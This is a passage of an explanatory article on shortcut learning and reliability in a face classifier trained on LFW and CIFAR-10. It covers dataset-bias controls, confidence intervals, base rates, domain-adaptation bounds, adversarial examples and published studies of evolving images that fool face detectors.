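The ordinary version of the network succeeded on 95.13 percent of the portraits on average across four groups: men and women with lighter and darker skin. It did best on lighter-skinned men. Amini and colleagues then changed how often each face appeared in training. A second part of the network learned to describe every face with a short list of numbers, which turned out to track properties such as skin tone, hair and the direction of the head. The chance of picking a face for training was proportional to the product, over all the numbers in its list, of

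1 / (*Q* + α)

where *Q* is how common that face's value is in the training data, and α sets the strength of the correction. Faces with unusual values therefore came up more often. With the smallest α the average rose to 97.36 percent, and the spread between the groups, measured as a standard deviation, fell from about 5.4 to 3.1 percentage points.

The portraits came from a third source, so the result is some evidence that a network trained this way can find faces outside its training collection. But every portrait contains a face, so the test, like one on LFW alone, measured only how many faces the network missed. The correction also does not address the link between source and label, because it changes only the mix of CelebA faces, and all the non-faces still come from ImageNet.

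### Controls for the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier

No one appears to have published the following tests for LFW and CIFAR-10, but a developer could run most of them in a few days. The percentages below are invented.

**Background without the face.** The Viola-Jones detector's box around the face leaves a 68-pixel margin on every side of an LFW photograph. A developer can cut a 68-pixel square from a corner of each photograph, discard any that show a bystander's face, shrink the rest to 32 pixels and give them to the classifier. If it labels most of these squares as faces, it is relying on something other than the face. A low score is weaker evidence that it relies on the face, because the corner shrinks by a factor of two, while the whole photograph shrinks by a factor of eight, and so the corner may lack the traces that the network uses.

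To test whether a network relies on the face or its surroundings, the developer can shrink all the images to 32 pixels, then swap the centres of an LFW image and a CIFAR-10 image. Both composites have a seam, so the seam can't explain a difference between their scores. If the composite with the LFW centre gets the higher face score, the network relies on the face or on something in the same place, such as skin colour, and if the one with the LFW border scores higher, it relies on the surroundings.

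Another useful test would be to train a new network on only the 8-pixel corners of the 32-pixel images, which lie outside the detector's box. Accuracy near 50 percent would mean that the corners contain little information about the source. Accuracy of 90 percent would mean that a network could score well without any face, although it wouldn't prove that the original classifier did so. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), a network classified images from Yale Faces B, a laboratory collection of faces, far better than chance from a 20-by-20-pixel piece of the top left corner, which contained no face.

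**Faces at CIFAR-10 resolution.** This test is for a developer who enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 250 pixels instead of shrinking the LFW photographs. The developer shrinks the LFW test faces to 32 pixels and enlarges them again with the same software, so that they are as blurred as the non-faces. If the share of faces found drops from, say, 98 to 20 percent, the network may have learned that sharp images are faces, or it may have learned real facial details that the blur removed. Testing sharp 250-pixel photographs of cats and trucks can help to settle which. If the network labels them as faces, it is probably responding to sharpness.

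If the network still classifies the blurred faces as faces, it does not need sharpness to do so. It could be relying on other traces of an image's source, since Liu and He's network could often identify which collection an image came from even at 32 pixels.

**Matched compression.** Saving both collections as JPEG files at the same quality adds new compression on top of any earlier processing, so it is better to choose the settings at random, without regard to the label. When Stojnić and colleagues compressed their training images this way, the trained network's output contained almost no information about an image's JPEG setting. The developer would train one classifier on the original images and another on the recompressed ones, then test both on CIFAR-10 pictures with LFW-like compression. If only the first classifier's face scores rise, it was using compression. If neither classifier's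 scores change, compression can be ruled out. The second result is more likely for the recipe, because shrinking the images removes most of the JPEG pattern.

**Non-faces from news photographs.** The most informative test uses the images in the third row of the table at the start of this section, which are areas without faces from the raw news photographs behind LFW. They include the false detections that Huang and colleagues threw out. The developer would process these areas in the same way as the faces, from the enlarged box to the JPEG compression. Suppose the classifier has a false positive rate of 2 percent on CIFAR-10. If the rate on the news images is also about 2 percent, the network can't be relying heavily on the source. If it is 60 percent, something is wrong, but the source may not be the reason. News photographs are full of hands, suits and microphones, which CIFAR-10 lacks,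 so the network may never have learned to reject them. The developer should therefore count the dogs, horses, cars and airplanes in the news photographs separately. CIFAR-10 has thousands of examples of each, so a network that accepts them as faces is probably responding to the source.

Torralba and Efros ran a similar experiment with person detectors. They kept each collection's test images of people but drew the negative examples (images without people) from six collections instead of one. Average precision, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect detector, fell from 67.4 to 52.2 for a detector trained on SUN09 and from 53.8 to 42.6 for one trained on PASCAL. The detector trained on ImageNet did not get worse, which they attributed to the great variety of ImageNet's negative examples. They recommended adding negative examples from other collections to the training data.

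The fourth row of the table needs faces processed the same way as the CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-100 has some in its classes of people, though the developer would have to pick out the close-ups. If the classifier finds nearly all LFW faces but misses most of the CIFAR-100 faces, it may have learned to treat anything that looks like a CIFAR picture as a non-face. Differences in pose and age could also cause some of the misses, so frontal pictures of adults make the fairest comparison.

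### When a network learns both

A network that fails one of these tests may still have learned a good deal about faces, since training doesn't force it to rely on a single property. DeGrave and colleagues found signs that their X-ray classifier relied on several. They trained another network to alter negative X-rays to resemble COVID-19 cases. This second network changed the lettering and the borders, but it also made the lungs more opaque, as the disease does. They concluded that real signs of disease accounted for some of their classifier's performance, though only a minority.

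A made-up calculation shows how this could work for faces. Suppose that the presence of a face adds 2 to *d*, the difference between the network's two totals, and its absence subtracts 2, while traces of LFW add 3 and traces of CIFAR-10 subtract 3. (Real networks don't combine evidence this neatly.)

| Image | *d* | Face score |
|---|---|---|
| LFW face | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 non-face | −2 − 3 = −5 | 0.01 |
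| News non-face | −2 + 3 = 1 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 face | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0.27 |

This network has learned to recognise faces, and it classifies every held-out image correctly. But it also accepts non-faces from news photographs and misses the faces in CIFAR-100, because its output depends more on where an image comes from than on whether it shows a face.

If the two weights were swapped, to 3 for the face and 2 for the source, the network would classify all four kinds of image correctly at a threshold of 0.5. But it would score a news non-face at 0.27 and a CIFAR-10 picture at 0.01. A developer who only counted right and wrong answers would miss this shortcut, but comparing the average scores would reveal it.

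## What mathematics says about a high test score

Suppose, for illustration, that the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier is right about 1,900 of 2,000 held-out images, or 95 percent. A developer can estimate how much this score would vary with a different random sample of test images, which is usually only slightly. A developer can also calculate how a 5 percent error rate would affect a program that scans a whole photograph. Mathematicians have proved some limits on the error for images from other sources, but these limits are of little practical help.

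### How exact the score is

The usual way to express the effect of chance is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range built so that it contains the true accuracy in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. For a measured accuracy *p* on *n* images, the simplest version, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes, is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

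With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 2,000, the margin of error is 0.0096, so the interval runs from about 94 to 96 percent. Using the recipe's full test set of 5,300 images would reduce the margin to 0.6 percentage points. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many images.

This formula is unreliable for small tests. If a program is right about 57 of 60 cases, also 95 percent, the formula gives an upper end of 100.5 percent. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a study of programs that classify people as autistic or not from brain scans, uses a better formula for this case, the Wilson interval, and gets 86.3 to 98.3 percent. For 1,900 out of 2,000, the Wilson interval is 94.0 to 95.9 percent, so the choice of formula hardly matters for a test that large.

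The simple formula for a confidence interval is unreliable when errors are rare. If the classifier accepts none of the 2,650 CIFAR-10 pictures in its test set, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true false positive rate were certainly zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes, avoids this by calculating exact probabilities. If the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* pictures is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The interval includes every *f* for which that chance is at least 2.5 percent. Here that means every rate up to 0.14 percent, or one false alarm in every 720 non-faces.

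All these formulas assume that the test images are drawn independently. Several pictures of one politician at one press conference are not independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. *Beyond Anatomy* also warns that its interval applies to a single fixed model and doesn't account for model selection. A developer who trains twenty networks and reports the one with the best test score will tend to overstate its accuracy.

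More seriously, the interval applies only to images from the same sources. With a million test images from LFW and CIFAR-10, the interval would shrink to 0.04 points either side, but the developer would know no more about how the classifier does on snapshots.

### When almost every window is a non-face

In the test set of the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier, half of the images are faces. In a photograph that a detector scans with a sliding window, nearly all the windows are non-faces. This changes the precision, the share of reported faces that really are faces, even if both error rates stay the same. With *N* windows, of which *F* contain a face, it is

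precision = *R* × *F* / (*R* × *F* + *f* × (*N* − *F*))

where *R* is the recall and *f* the false positive rate.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95 percent of faces and 95 percent of non-faces, and a photograph has 100,000 windows, five of which are each filled by a face. On average, the classifier finds 4.75 faces and accepts 5 percent of the other 99,995 windows, which makes about 5,000 false alarms. Its precision is 4.75 out of roughly 5,005, or 0.1 percent, compared with 95 percent on a balanced test set. Its accuracy is 95 percent in both cases. A program that never reported a face would have an accuracy of 99.995 percent on the photograph.

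The next table keeps the recall at 95 percent and lowers the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms in the photograph | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (5%) | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 98% |

For half of the reported faces to be real, the false positive rate has to be about 1 in 21,000. Viola and Jones reported the same problem with an early version of their detector in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004). It found 95 percent of faces with a false positive rate of 1 in 14,084. They called this promising but said a practical detector needs a rate closer to 1 in 1,000,000. Their main test used 130 photographs containing 507 faces, and a full scan produced 75,081,800 windows, or about 578,000 per photograph. At a rate of 1 in 14,084, the early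 detector would produce about 41 false alarms per photograph.

The finished detector, a cascade of 38 stages, found 91.4 percent of the faces in this test with 50 false detections, about one for every 1.5 million windows. Its precision, the share of its detections that were real faces, was roughly 90 percent. At a more lenient setting, it found 93.9 percent of the faces but made 167 false detections, and its precision fell to about 74 percent.

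A cascade reaches such low rates because a window has to pass every stage, so the stages' pass rates multiply. Viola and Jones give the example of ten stages that each let through 99 percent of the faces and 30 percent of the non-faces that reach them. Together they let through 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, of the faces and 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million, of the non-faces. This works only if the tenth stage can still reject 70 percent of the non-faces that got past the first nine, which are the hardest to reject. Viola and Jones therefore trained each later stage on false detections by the earlier stages, which they collected from about 350 million windows in 9,500 images without faces.

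The LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier trains on about 10,600 non-faces, and its test set is also too small to show whether its false positive rate is low enough. By the Clopper-Pearson calculation, a developer would have to test it on about 3.7 million non-faces with no false positives to establish a rate below 1 in 1,000,000, and CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 pictures in total.

The calculation for the photograph with five faces is too pessimistic in one respect. Neighbouring windows overlap, so false alarms tend to cluster, and detectors merge overlapping hits into one. But even if every 50 false alarms merged into one, 100 would remain, and precision would be about 4.5 percent. The calculation also uses the 5 percent from CIFAR-10, while the windows of a photograph show pieces of wall, sky and sleeve. The classifier might reject these more or less easily than it rejects cats, and we can't tell which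 from base rates.

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) describes general object detectors that work in two stages. The first stage picks out 1,000 to 2,000 boxes that are likely to contain an object, and the second classifies only those. With 2,000 boxes, five faces and 95 percent accuracy on each class, there are about 100 false alarms for 4.75 hits, a precision of 4.5 percent. That is nearly fifty times the precision with 100,000 windows, but still too low to be useful unless the false positive rate falls. The first stage has also removed most of the easy background, so the second will probably be wrong about more than 5 percent of what is left. Nor can the second stage recover a face that the first one missed.

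A one-stage detector classifies about 100,000 locations directly, so the same arithmetic applies as for the sliding window. Lin and colleagues found that the imbalance also disrupts training. Each easy piece of background adds only a small penalty, but there are so many that their total can far exceed the penalties for the few objects. They multiplied each penalty by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the score for the correct label. At a score of 0.9 this divides the penalty by 100, so training concentrates on the locations the network still gets wrong.

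### Error on images from elsewhere

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error when the images in use differ from those in training. They call the two kinds of images the source domain and the target domain. For the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier, the source domain is both collections together, and the target domain could be small squares cut from phone snapshots. Apart from a term for the finite number of images, the limit is

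target error ≤ source error + *D*/2 + λ

The first term on the right is the error rate on the source domain, 5 percent in the running example. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest total error on the two domains that the network could reach with any single setting of its weights. *D* is a distance between the domains. Any two classifiers that the network could become disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and *D* is twice the largest difference between those fractions across all such pairs.

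The proof takes three steps. Call the trained classifier *h* and the one with the best joint error *h\**.

1. On a target image, *h* can be wrong only if *h\** is wrong or the two disagree. The target error of *h* is therefore at most the target error of *h\** plus the share of target images on which they disagree.
2. By the definition of *D*, that share is at most *D*/2 larger than the share of source images on which they disagree.
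3. On a source image, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. The share of source images on which they disagree is therefore at most the source error of *h* plus the source error of *h\**.

Adding these up gives the formula, because the two errors of *h\** together are λ.

Nobody can check every pair of classifiers, but Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate this kind of distance by training a second classifier to tell source images from target images. If that classifier mislabels a share *q* of a new set of images, drawn equally from the two domains, then *D*/2 is at least about 1 − 2*q*. *D*/2 could be larger, because a better classifier might separate the domains more accurately. The table uses invented values of 5 percent for the source error and 2 percent for λ.

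| Accuracy at telling the domains apart | *D*/2, at least | Limit on the target error |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 17% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 57% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 87% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 105% |

An error rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the last row rules out nothing. The row for 90 percent is hardly more useful, since guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent. Liu and He found that networks are good at telling collections apart, so for a network trained on LFW and CIFAR-10 and used on snapshots, the limit on its error rate is probably too high to be reassuring.

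A classifier with a high limit may still do well, but it can also fail as badly as the limit allows. For example, the made-up network in the previous section gave more weight to where an image came from than to whether it showed a face. If the target domain consists of news non-faces and CIFAR-100 faces, the network's source error is 0 and its target error is 100 percent. The version with the weights swapped makes no errors on either domain, so λ is 0. The two versions agree on every source image and disagree on every target image, so *D*/2 is 1 and the limit is 100 percent.

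The same example shows why a small λ does not guarantee a good detector. For face detection, λ is probably small, since a network trained on both domains would presumably do well on both. But a small λ means only that a good classifier exists, and training on LFW and CIFAR-10 may produce a different one.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, examined 25 published limits of this kind and found that none of the original papers had calculated the full value. Many include λ or a similar term, which nobody can estimate without labelled target images. They calculated four limits that looked usable, for networks that classified handwritten digits and X-rays, and all four came out above 100 percent. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to choose a starting point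 for the calculation, but they also had to assume that every kind of target image could occur in the source domain. That assumption fails for a detector trained on LFW and CIFAR-10 and then used on images of palms, statues and wallpaper.

The term for the finite number of images, left out above, makes the bound even looser. It grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many images a type of classifier can label in every possible way. For a small network with a VC dimension of 100,000 and 5,300 images from each domain, that term alone would be about 75, and a bound above 1 is already useless.

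*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about how the domains differ, no method can work out a classifier's accuracy on the target domain from labelled source images and unlabelled target images. The same target images could have different correct labels, and the classifier's accuracy depends on which labels are correct. According to *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), the source data don't determine the labels of target images outside the range of the source images. For the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier, striped patterns are one example.

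A developer can estimate the classifier's accuracy on target images by labeling some of them. If the developer labels 400 randomly chosen squares from real snapshots and the classifier gets 95 percent of them right, the simple confidence interval gives its accuracy on such squares to within about two points.

### How small changes add up

Some images lie very close to a training image and still get the wrong answer. The simplest case is a classifier with a linear score, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products:

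*d* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Here the *x* values are the 3,072 numbers that make up a 32-by-32 colour picture, scaled between 0 and 1, and *b* is a constant. As before, a positive *d* means "face".

Suppose that someone may change each number by at most ε. Changing *x*₁ by ε moves the score by ε times *w*₁, upwards if the change has the same sign as the weight. To raise the score as far as possible, one therefore increases every number that has a positive weight and decreases every number that has a negative one. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score rises by

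ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

If ε is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, and the weights average 0.05 (ignoring signs), the score rises by 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.05, or about 4.8. That is enough to move it from −2.4 to +2.4, which raises the face score from 0.08 to 0.92.

This derivation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They point out that the change to the score grows with the number of pixels, even though the largest change to any one pixel stays the same. They also explain why random noise has so little effect. If each number goes up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel. With weights that are all 0.05 in size, the score typically moves by about 0.09, about 55 times less than with the chosen signs. A classifier can therefore be very reliable on noisy pictures and still be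 easy to fool deliberately.

The rise is often smaller than the formula allows, because a number already at 0 can't go down and one already at 1 can't go up. In the black borders of some LFW images, for example, only increases are possible. Goodfellow and colleagues still found a large effect in a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the weights. That change is much larger than 8/255.

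Most neural networks are linear in pieces. Between layers they usually apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. As long as the same units stay at zero, the score is a linear function of the pixels. When a unit switches on or off, the weights of that function change, so the set of all possible pictures divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work if the weights at the starting picture are used to choose the signs.

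The trick does work on many networks, but the explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where networks switch from one linear region to the next along a straight line between a picture and its altered version. The line crossed many regions, more than lines in random directions did, so the networks were unusually far from linear where they would have to be linear for the explanation to hold. The derivation still proves that even a simple classifier can be vulnerable, but the size of the effect in a particular deep network has to be measured.

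### Confidence far from the training images

The division into regions also means that a ReLU network can give high scores to pictures that are nothing like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying all the numbers in almost any input by a large enough factor brings the network's score for one of the possible answers as close to 1 as one likes.

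To see why, take a picture *x* and multiply all its numbers by a factor α that keeps growing. The result moves along a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves one can never come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on the weights stay the same, and the score for the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier is

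*d*(α*x*) = α*s* + *a*

where *s* is the sum of each number in *x* times its weight in that last region, and *a* is a constant. Unless *s* is exactly zero, the score grows without limit, upwards or downwards. In an invented example with *s* = 0.5 and *a* = −3, a factor of 10 gives a *d* of 2 and a face score of 0.88, and a factor of 20 gives a *d* of 7 and a face score of 0.999. The theorem has one condition, that no two answers have identical weights in the same region, and Hein and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a normally trained network would violate it in all the regions that matter.

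Pixel values, however, have a maximum. If the brightest value in a picture is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying by more than 1.25 makes it brighter than white, which no image file can store. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images for this reason. It proves that the network becomes extremely confident somewhere along the line, but that point may lie outside the range of possible pictures.

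The limited range alone doesn't keep scores low, though. In the linear example, suppose half of the 3,072 weights are positive. The picture with the highest score has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 everywhere else. Its score is 1,536 × 0.05, or about 77, plus the constant *b*. Unless *b* is strongly negative, the face score is then extremely close to 1. Whether this picture looks like a face depends on the pattern of the weights, and the training penalty doesn't require it to look like one.

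Hein and colleagues also tested pictures within the permitted range. They generated 10,000 pictures of random noise and found the smallest factor by which each had to be multiplied before a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave one of its ten classes a score of 99.9 percent. The median factor was 8.1. They then brought the numbers back into the permitted range, and in 99.9 percent of cases the network still gave one class a score above 95 percent. After multiplication by 8.1, nearly nine in ten of the numbers in such a picture would be above 1, so if the excess is cut off, the result is mostly white with coloured specks. Any image file can store such a picture, but it doesn't look like a frog, a truck or any of the other classes. Searches can also find high-scoring pictures without multiplication.

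This evidence is incomplete for a face detector, because high confidence is a problem only when the answer is wrong. The theorem allows *s* to be negative, in which case the classifier correctly becomes ever more certain that the picture is not a face. The experiment used ten classes, none of which fits a picture of noise, so every confident answer was an error, whereas a face detector can correctly answer "not a face".

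Developers can reduce the problem by training on noise. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network to give all ten classes equal scores on noise pictures, and also on the nearby pictures that most raised its confidence. When they repeated the multiplication test on this network, only 3.4 percent of the pictures still scored above 95 percent after being returned to the permitted range, and the network classified CIFAR-10 pictures no less accurately than the first. The remedy is simpler for a face detector, because developers can add noise to the training set with the correct label, "not a face". The second CIFAR-10 network had mixed results on photographs of unfamiliar things, which a detector in ordinary use receives far more often than noise. The average score of the top answer fell from 80 to 26 percent on photographs of house numbers, but stayed at 76.4 percent on pictures from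 CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from CIFAR-10's.

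## Experiments that build images a detector takes for faces

Computer searches that generate images to fool a detector sometimes produce a picture that people also see as a face. Most published searches used detectors and networks that are now about ten years old or older, so their numbers are out of date. Nobody appears to have repeated them on a face detector from 2025 or 2026, or on the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier.

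### Two ways to search

Evolutionary search imitates breeding. It needs only the detector's scores, not its weights.

1. The program makes a first set of images at random, say 50 of them.
2. It runs the detector on each image. The score serves as the image's "fitness".
3. It keeps the fittest images and discards most of the others.
4. It makes a new set from the survivors by changing them slightly at random (mutation) and often by combining parts of two images (crossover).
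5. It returns to step 2, and stops after a fixed number of rounds, called generations.

The outcome depends partly on the encoding, the way the program stores an image. A direct encoding stores one number for each pixel or colour value, and random changes to it look like television static. An indirect encoding stores a formula that calculates a pixel's brightness from its position, *x* and *y*. For example, sin(20*x*) draws about three vertical stripes if *x* runs from 0 to 1. Changing the 20 changes every stripe at once, so images from formulas tend to have symmetry and repeated shapes.

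Gradient ascent needs access to the network's weights. For every pixel, the program calculates how much the score would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly, then changes all the pixels at once:

new *x*ᵢ = old *x*ᵢ + η × (rise in *d* per unit of *x*ᵢ)

Here *d* is again the total for "face" minus the total for "not a face", and η is a small step size. Gradient ascent changes the image and keeps the weights fixed, the reverse of training. For a classifier with a linear score, the quantity in brackets is the pixel's weight. For a deep network it depends on the current image, so the program recalculates it after every step.

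Plain gradient ascent tends to produce noisy pictures. Programmers often add a penalty for extreme pixel values, or rotate the image a little between steps so that only patterns the detector still responds to at slightly different angles remain. These additions make the pictures easier to recognise, so a recognisable picture depends partly on them as well as on the detector.

### Searches on face detectors

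In *Genetic Algorithms*, Brandy (2009) describes an early search for images that a face detector would take for faces. He worked for Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, which made face detection software, and scored the images with a slightly modified version of its detector. His program used mutation without crossover, and the first version he tried produced reasonable faces. They were blurry because the detector worked at low resolution, and he advises readers to view them from a few feet away. He doesn't report how often the search failed.

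A larger experiment gave much less face-like results. Machado, Correia and Romero (2012), in *Expression-Based Evolution of Faces*, stored greyscale images as formulas and evolved them against three Viola-Jones detectors from OpenCV. These detectors answer only yes or no, which gives a search nothing to work with while every image still gets a no. The researchers therefore read intermediate results from inside the cascade:

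fitness = 10*n* + (1 × *m*₁ + 2 × *m*₂ + … + *n* × *m*ₙ)

Here, *n* is the number of stages the image passes and *m*ᵢ is the margin by which it passes stage *i*. A hypothetical image that passes three stages with margins of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a fitness of 30 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 31.2. An image that barely passes four stages scores above 40, so the search moves deeper into the cascade.

Each detector guided 30 runs of 100 generations, with 50 images in each generation. All 90 runs found images that the detector accepted. The researchers judged that only 14 runs produced something that looked like a face seen from the front, and several of those images resembled cartoon characters or masks. Most runs had found what Machado and colleagues call "shortcuts", patterns that the detector accepted even though they didn't resemble a face.

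Images that scored well on the first detector tended to score well on the second, and vice versa. The third detector gave high scores only to images from its own runs, which Machado and colleagues take as a sign that it was more robust. But all 30 searches against it also succeeded. It is evidently much easier to build a detector that rejects images made for another detector than one that withstands a direct search.

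A search can also look for the opposite error, faces that a detector misses. In *X-Faces* (2016), Correia, Martins and colleagues cut eyes, eyebrows, noses and mouths out of photographs and pasted them onto other faces in new combinations, rewarding those that the detector rejected. They trained one detector on 200 faces and another on those 200 plus 300 more. Against the first, the search took fewer than ten generations on average to make its best composite undetectable as a face. Against the second, some runs had still not succeeded after 50 generations. All the parts came from the 200 faces used to train both detectors, so recombining features from the training faces was enough to cause misses.

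### Removing a face that the detector still finds

In *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, McCoyd and Wagner (2016) started from a photograph of a face and tried to remove as much of the face as possible while OpenCV's Viola-Jones detector still reported one. Simply blending the face into a picture of granite failed, because the detector stopped detecting the face at 16 percent granite, while the researchers could still see it up to 58 percent.

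They then wrote a program that picks a pixel at random, moves it halfway towards the matching pixel of the granite picture or another cover image, and undoes the change if the detector no longer finds the face. The program needs only yes-or-no answers from the detector. With granite, sand or plain white as the cover image, the detector accepted the final pictures as faces, though they did not look like faces to the researchers. But it rejected these pictures when the researchers showed them on a tablet and filmed them with a webcam.

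To make images that would still fool the detector through a webcam, McCoyd and Wagner simulated the webcam's blur, noise and shifts in brightness, and kept an edit to the image only if the detector found the face in all ten simulated shots. With a white cover image, the result looked like abstract art made of dots. When the pictures were shown on a real tablet and captured by the webcam, the detector found a face in one of them 97 percent of the time, and in a later picture from the same run 70 percent of the time. The simulation was at best a rough guide, since it predicted 100 percent for two earlier pictures from the run that the detector then accepted only 18 and 9 percent of the time. This version of the attack failed when the cover image was granite.

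The paper's abstract mentions images that work after being printed and photographed, but the experiments displayed them on a tablet screen instead of printing them. McCoyd and Wagner judged for themselves whether a face was visible, and they concede that it is easier to see in the pictures that the detector still accepted through a webcam. Since every search began with a real face, the detector may have been responding to remnants of that face. The patterns that Machado and colleagues evolved contain no such remnants because they began as random formulas.

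### High confidence in unrecognisable images

The best-known study of synthetic fooling images, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), is about general image classifiers. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that two neural networks would classify with high confidence. One network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The other, AlexNet, sorted photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The table gives each network's median confidence in the images at the end of the search.

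| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST digits | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet photographs | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet photographs | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digit images looked nothing like handwriting. The direct search mostly failed on the ImageNet network, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes it still found images that the network classified with at least 99 percent confidence. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images that reached 99.99 percent confidence on the ImageNet network.

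Many of the indirect images contained part of the object they were classified as. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Patterns often repeated across the picture, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence in many images dropped slightly. They concluded that the networks had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects. For a face detector, an equivalent image would be one covered in eyes.

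Their main explanation is that a classifier assigns every possible image to one of its classes, including the vast majority that resemble nothing in the training data. The region it assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the region that contains photographs of baseballs, and an image deep inside the larger region scores highly even if it is far from any photograph. The theorem in the previous section about confidence far from the training images has a similar basis.

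Some of the images made to fool one network also fooled others. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second ImageNet network of the same design from a different random start. On average, 64 percent of the images made for one network got the same top answer from the other, but both networks were at least 99 percent confident for only 6 percent of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on about 20 percent. Averaging the scores of three networks did not prevent fooling. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average score of at least 90 percent for 231 of the classes.

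A developer can train a face detector to reject such patterns, as with the noise pictures in the previous section. Whether this would protect the detector depends on the results of repeating the search after retraining.

### Putting the images back into training

In *Improving Face Detection* (2012), Machado, Correia and Romero trained a Viola-Jones detector on 1,905 faces and 1,905 other images. They then evolved images that it wrongly accepted as faces, added them to the training set as non-faces and retrained the detector. They did this 30 times from the same starting detector, with one evolutionary run each time. On average, the new detectors produced 25 percent fewer false alarms on two sets of ordinary test images. They also found slightly fewer faces, 844 out of 902 instead of 852.

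A follow-up, *Improving Haar Cascade Classifiers Through the Synthesis of New Training Examples* (Correia, Machado and Romero, 2012), pooled the images from 30 runs and compared ways of choosing which to add to the training set. Some versions used a second detector, FDLib, to filter out evolved images that might really look like faces. The researchers tested the resulting classifiers on three sets of images with 1,213 faces in total.

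| Evolved images added as non-faces | Faces found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,045 | 1,018 |
| Images from one run (average) | 1,040 | 884 |
| Images that a person picked | 1,043 | 543 |
| All accepted images, without exact duplicates | 1,062 | 615 |
| All accepted images, without near-duplicates | 1,037 | 930 |
| Only those FDLib rejected, without exact duplicates | 1,022 | 488 |
| Only those FDLib rejected, without near-duplicates | 1,018 | 409 |

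Every version reduced false alarms, in one case by 60 percent. The differences between the versions are harder to interpret, because removing near-duplicates made the result much worse in one comparison and better in the other. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since each of the last five rows comes from a single trained detector.

Both studies measured false alarms on ordinary images but did not report whether a new search could fool the retrained detectors. Nguyen and colleagues ran that test on a digit network. They added an eleventh class for fooling images, retrained the network, evolved new images against it, added those to the training set, and continued for 15 rounds. By the end, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found unrecognisable images that the latest network classified as digits with a median confidence of 99.15 percent.

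On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence that a new search could reach from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this is because images drawn from formulas are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. To check what the retrained network had learned, they gave it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on a website using the same kind of formula. It put 45 of them in the class for fooling images, so it had partly learned the drawing style. A search that draws in a different style, such as gradient ascent, might therefore still succeed.

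The LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier falls between these two cases. Its training images are photographs, as in ImageNet, but they are tiny and number only about 21,000. Retraining it on evolved patterns would probably reduce its false alarms on similar patterns. The developer would have to run the search again, preferably with a different encoding, to find out whether the classifier had become harder to fool in general.

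### Why only some searches produce faces

Brandy's search produced recognisable faces, but most of the others did not. Gradient ascent on the neural-network detector in dlib, a free software library, can also produce recognisable faces, with clear eyes and mouths. These cases differ in the search method, the encoding, the detector and the non-face images it trained on, so comparing them directly does little to explain why the results differ. Some comparisons within a single experiment are more useful.

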